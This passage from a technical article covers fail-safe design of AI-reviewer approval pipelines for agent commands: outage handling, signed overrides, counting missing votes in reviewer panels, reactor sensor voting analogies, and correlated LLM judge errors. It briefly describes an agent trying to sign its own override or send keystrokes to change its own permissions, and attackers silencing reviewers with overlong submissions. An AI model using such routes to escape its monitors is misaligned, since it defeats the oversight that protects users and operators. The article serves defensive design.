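            verdict = ask_reviewer(submission, timeout = 20 seconds)
        else if reviewer_is_up() and person_queue_has_room():
            queue_for_person(submission)

        if valid(verdict, id):
            log(id, verdict)
            return RUN if verdict is "approve", otherwise BLOCK

        wait()                        # longer each time, up to a minute

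    log(id, "not reviewed: expired")
    return BLOCK
```

The function `valid` accepts only an explicit "approve" or "reject" from the expected reviewer, for the exact submission identified by its hash. An approval also requires evidence of inspection. Anything else, including a blank answer, leaves the submission on hold.

The program sends a submission to a person only if the reviewer is working and has failed on that submission twice. During an outage, `reviewer_is_up` is false, so submissions wait and don't fill the queue for people. After the outage, each one gets two new attempts. To check whether the reviewer is up, the pipeline can see if it is answering other requests or send it a simple test submission every minute.

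The override is for submissions too urgent to hold during an outage. It should cover one exact submission, name the person who signed it and the reason, and expire soon afterwards. The log records the submission as not reviewed, and the team should review it once the reviewer is back. The design in *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly records every approval against a named person, so that someone can later trace approvals given by reflex. Recording a name doesn't make the person read more carefully, and the design does not cover the quality of their judgement.

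The agent must not be able to sign an override or answer an escalation itself. An agent that can control a terminal could plausibly try to do either. By default, Claude Code's reviewer blocks Claude from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own window, because Claude could use them to change its own permissions. The reviewer also blocks Claude from approving its own pull requests. Keeping the signing key on a machine that the agent can't reach is safer still, because that protection doesn't depend on a reviewer recognising the attempt.

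### Breaking the reviewer on purpose

This procedure is untested until the reviewer fails, so it is better to cause a failure deliberately at a quiet time. A good test submission does something harmless and visible, such as creating an empty file called `ran.txt`. If the file appears when it shouldn't, the pipeline has failed open, regardless of what its log records.

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
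| Leave the reviewer working and have it approve the submission | The file appears |
| Switch the reviewer off | The pipeline holds the submission, then blocks it as "not reviewed" |
| Return a blank, a `0`, an empty list or half a word | No file, and the log doesn't record an approval or a rejection |
| Return "not approved" | No file |
| Return an approval for a different submission | No file |
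| Switch the reviewer off and send 1,000 submissions | The queue for people stays short, and the reviewer handles the backlog when it returns |
| Restart the pipeline while it is holding a submission | The submission is still on hold |
| Escalate a submission and let nobody answer | The pipeline blocks it at the time limit |
| Sign an override, then change one character of the submission | No file |

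The first test is needed because a pipeline that blocks everything would pass most of the others. The "Not approved" test catches a program that only searches the answer for the word "approved". The tests that wait for the time limit are easier to run with the limit set to one minute instead of ten hours.

A team testing a commercial agent can't switch off the vendor's reviewer, but it can interfere with the connection, as Adam Langley did when he tested browsers. With Claude Code, two faults that look similar from outside are worth simulating. A response cut off before the review results arrive should lead to a denial, while one that finishes normally without any results should make Claude Code switch to its own reviewing model.

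These tests need repeating after updates. A team that relied on Claude Code to end an unattended run after repeated blocks would have lost that limit through an update, without changing its own code.

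## Counting missing votes when several reviewers decide

Many pipelines consult several reviewers at once and let a submission through if enough of them approve. If one doesn't answer, the pipeline can count the missing vote as a rejection, count it as an approval, or drop it and decide from the votes that arrived.

Suppose a submission needs two approvals from a panel of three, and one reviewer times out. If the pipeline counts the missing vote as a rejection, both remaining reviewers have to approve. If it counts the vote as an approval, only one of them has to. If it drops the vote, it needs another rule for a one-to-one tie.

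Dropping a missing vote often favors one outcome. If every reviewer must approve, dropping the vote has the same effect as counting it as an approval, because that reviewer could only have changed the result by objecting. Dropping it has the same effect as counting it as a rejection when only one approval is needed.

Researchers sometimes replace missing votes with random ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this with unreadable answers from a panel of language models. It was harmless in that study because fewer than 0.1% of answers were unreadable, but a pipeline that did the same would approve about half of the items its reviewer failed to judge.

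### A two-of-three panel, worked through

Suppose each reviewer gives no answer 5% of the time, independently of the other reviewers and of the submission. When it does answer, it wrongly approves 10% of harmful submissions and wrongly rejects 2% of harmless ones. Suppose also that the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

If each vote has probability p of counting as an approval, the probability of at least two approvals out of three is

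3p²(1 − p) + p³.

A reviewer answers and wrongly approves a harmful submission with probability 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. If silence counts as a rejection, p is 0.095, and the panel passes about 2.5% of harmful submissions. If silence counts as an approval, p rises by 0.05 to 0.145, and the panel passes about 5.7%.

The same formula gives the chance of two votes against a harmless submission. Each reviewer answers and wrongly rejects it with probability 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. If silence counts as approval, that is the only way a reviewer can vote against it, and the panel blocks about 0.1% of harmless submissions. If silence counts as rejection, the probability of a vote against rises to 0.069, and the panel blocks about 1.4%.

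If every reviewer always answered, the panel would pass 2.8% of harmful submissions and block 0.1% of harmless ones. Counting silence as rejection lets slightly fewer harmful submissions through, because a silent reviewer can't wrongly approve anything.

### When one reviewer is left

Dropping missing votes works fairly well with these numbers. If the pipeline blocks ties and submissions that get no votes, it passes 2.6% of harmful submissions and blocks 0.7% of harmless ones.

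If each of three reviewers is independently silent 5% of the time, exactly two are silent 0.7% of the time (3 × 0.05² × 0.95), and the third then decides alone. A lone reviewer passes 10% of harmful submissions. This hardly changes the average pass rate when silence is random, but someone who can silence two reviewers, perhaps with a submission too long for them to read, has a 10% chance of getting each harmful submission through.

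Microsoft's *Grader* describes a panel of several models that judge an agent's work in tests. If a judge times out or returns malformed output, the software drops it and combines the remaining scores. The panel fails only if every judge fails, and the listed settings don't include a minimum number of verdicts. One setting uses the lowest score, so any single judge can reject the work. If the strictest judge times out, though, its low score is lost and the result can only stay the same or rise. This is tolerable in a test tool that records which judges failed, but a team shouldn't reuse it unchanged to approve commands.

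Filling in a missing score can be worse than leaving it out. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that one corrupted judge can bias a plain average without limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bias is limited but can still decide the result. If two judges give 0.7 and the software records a missing third score as 0, the average is 0.47, below Microsoft's default pass mark of 0.5. The median would still be 0.7.

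Requiring a minimum number of real verdicts prevents a single reviewer from deciding when the others fail to respond. On a panel of three, requiring two verdicts and blocking submissions that fall short, tie or are rejected gives the same results as counting missing votes as rejections, because both rules require two real approvals. The minimum is more useful if the pipeline holds submissions with too few verdicts instead of blocking them. The panel then blocks 0.6% of harmless submissions and holds 0.7% of all submissions until the reviewers recover.

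The two rules also differ on larger panels. Suppose three of seven reviewers are silent and the others vote three to one in favour. The submission passes under a rule that requires at least four verdicts, but fails under one that counts silence as rejection and requires four approvals.

### When all three go silent together

Three reviewers that depend on the same provider may all go down at once. Suppose they answer together 95% of the time and are silent together the other 5%. Each is as reliable as before, but all three are now silent on one submission in 20, compared with one in 8,000 when the silences were independent.

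If missing votes count as approvals, every harmful submission passes during an outage and 2.8% pass the rest of the time, so about 7.7% pass overall (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028). If missing votes count as rejections, the panel blocks about 5.1% of harmless submissions (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0012).

| Rule for missing votes | Harmful passed, independent silence | Harmless blocked, independent silence | Harmful passed, shared outage | Harmless blocked, shared outage |
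|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as rejection | 2.5% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Count as approval | 5.7% | 0.1% | 7.7% | 0.1% |
| Drop, and block ties and empty panels | 2.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Drop, block ties, and hold if fewer than two verdicts arrive | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

The last row leaves out whatever happens to the held submissions later, which make up 5% of the total in the shared-outage case.

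These figures use the earlier losses of 50 for a false approval and 1 for a false rejection, with 1% of submissions harmful. When reviewers go silent independently, counting silence as rejection gives a total loss of about 262 per 10,000 submissions, compared with 295 for counting it as approval. In a shared outage, counting silence as rejection is worse, with a loss of 639 compared with 394 for approval. This agrees with the earlier result for a single reviewer in a complete outage.

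Holding is better still if the delay does little harm. If the full panel eventually judges the 500 held submissions, the loss is about 152 plus the loss from waiting. That total is lower than the loss from approving them as long as each delay adds less than about 0.5, or half the loss from a false rejection.

Real panels probably fall between the two cases. Safety engineers use a common-cause factor to describe how much equipment fails together. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) defines it as the chance that a failure in one channel also affects all the other working channels. If half of each reviewer's silences are shared, counting silence as approval passes 6.6% of harmful submissions, and counting it as rejection blocks 3.1% of harmless ones. Using separate providers should lower the factor, but three providers reached through one gateway can still go silent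 at the same time.

### How safety systems count a broken sensor

Chemical plants and reactors use panels of sensors to decide when to shut down. The sensors vote to stop the process, whereas reviewers vote to let something proceed, so "one out of two" means that either sensor can stop the plant. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) compares four arrangements using the same example sensor:

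| Votes needed to shut down | Chance of failing to shut down when needed | Needless shutdowns, relative to one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 3.3% | 1 |
| One out of two | 0.14% | 2 |
| Two out of two | 6.6% | About 1/1,550 |
| Two out of three | 0.43% | About 1/520 |

Adding a second sensor can reduce either missed dangers or needless shutdowns, but it roughly doubles the other. A two-out-of-three vote reduces both compared with a single sensor, which is why plants pay for a third.

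Kenexis describes circuits in which a loss of power triggers the shutdown. A broken wire therefore counts as a vote to stop, much like treating an absent review as a rejection. A switch whose contacts have welded shut is more dangerous and closer to an empty approval, because it keeps signaling normal conditions and nobody discovers the fault until the plant needs to stop. According to GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a broken wire in a two-out-of-three system effectively leaves a one-out-of-two system, while a welded switch leaves a two-out-of-two system.

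Reactor rules set out in advance how operators can count a sensor they know has failed. TSTF's *Provide applicable Required Action when more than one instrumentation channel is inoperable* (1998), a proposed change to the standard specifications for one family of US reactors, describes the procedure. Where three channels control the emergency systems, operators have an hour to set a failed channel to "trip", so that either of the other two can start those systems. The reactor's shutdown system has four channels, and operators may set one failed channel to trip or bypass it. If two fail, they must trip one and bypass the other, so that either of the remaining two can shut the reactor down. The proposal extended the written rules to cases where more channels fail, and for many functions operators must then shut the reactor down within six hours.

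Current guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an interlock that physically prevents operators from bypassing a second channel when one is already bypassed. With one bypassed, the system needs two votes from the remaining three and can still shut the reactor down if another channel fails. The interlock works like a rule requiring a minimum number of real verdicts, but nobody has to remember it under pressure.

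Other plants choose differently. *Technologies for configuring voting blocks associated with a process control system* (2023), a patent, describes software that lets an engineer count the first bad sensor as normal and the second as a vote to stop. A separate setting applies when the scheme requires more votes than there are working sensors. An approval pipeline should have both settings, and the second is easy to forget.

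Blocking on any known fault has a drawback here too, because one failure can stop the whole system. Reliabilityweb's *Why a single safety controller failure triggered a gas turbine trip* describes a turbine that shut down after one of its three safety controllers failed, although engineers often assume that such a system will keep running. Curtiss-Wright's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Testing* (2023) reports that many nuclear plants now bypass a channel while testing it, whereas some set it to trip. The company sells equipment for bypass testing, but it also notes that the NRC allows bypassing because the added risk is very small, and limits how long it can last. An approval pipeline could similarly drop a reviewer's vote during a short maintenance window, as long as the vote can't stay dropped for months.

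### Discarding empty votes before the count

A single empty approval can greatly weaken a panel. If one of three reviewers approves everything unread and the other two answer normally, a harmful submission needs only one wrong approval from those two, which happens 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the time. If the pipeline detects and discards the empty approval, both of the other reviewers have to approve, and only 1% of harmful submissions pass. However, about 4% of harmless submissions then fail to get both approvals, so it makes sense to ask for a replacement vote before blocking a submission.

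The pipeline has to discard empty votes before it checks for the minimum number of verdicts. If three approvals meet the minimum and the pipeline only then discards two of them as empty, the remaining reviewer decides alone.

Empty votes can also share a cause. If one program prepares the input for all three reviewers and sends each a blank document, all three may approve it without having any content to review. Comparing their verdicts would not reveal this, but recording a separate hash of what each reviewer received would.

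### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

The two-of-three calculation assumed that reviewers make mistakes independently, which is a poor assumption for language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

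A common measure of how correlated errors weaken a panel is the effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, scoring them against the majority answer of 100 people. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent votes that agreed would almost certainly be right.

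Some of those errors may reflect ambiguous sentences, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained little of the panel's shortfall. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better on every task. In *SynthAVE* (2026), by contrast, a panel of 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shopping beat every individual judge, even though their votes were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a family already on the panel.

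Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making their three votes equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The majority was wrong on 6.7% of the 400 pairs, compared with about 1.8% expected from three independent judges with an 8% error rate.

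As a rough calculation for the two-of-three panel, suppose that all three reviewers share a single judgement 56% of the time and judge independently otherwise, which gives a correlation of 0.56. When every reviewer answers, the panel passes 0.56 × 0.10 + 0.44 × 0.028, or about 6.8%, of harmful submissions. That is worse than the 5.7% that pass when silences are independent and count as approvals. Losing two reviewers also matters less than it seemed, because the remaining reviewer's 10% is closer to the full panel's rate. The studies measured preferences and labels, so the correlation for dangerous commands could be quite different.

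Using separate providers therefore protects better against shared outages than against shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the small models were much less accurate. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a second set of comparisons, the mixed panel did best.

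Kohli found that established methods for weighting votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even with access to the correct answers. For code, a good test suite is probably a more useful third vote than another leading model, since running a program can expose errors that every model misses when reading it. If the suite runs on the team's own machines, it can also keep working while the model provider is down.
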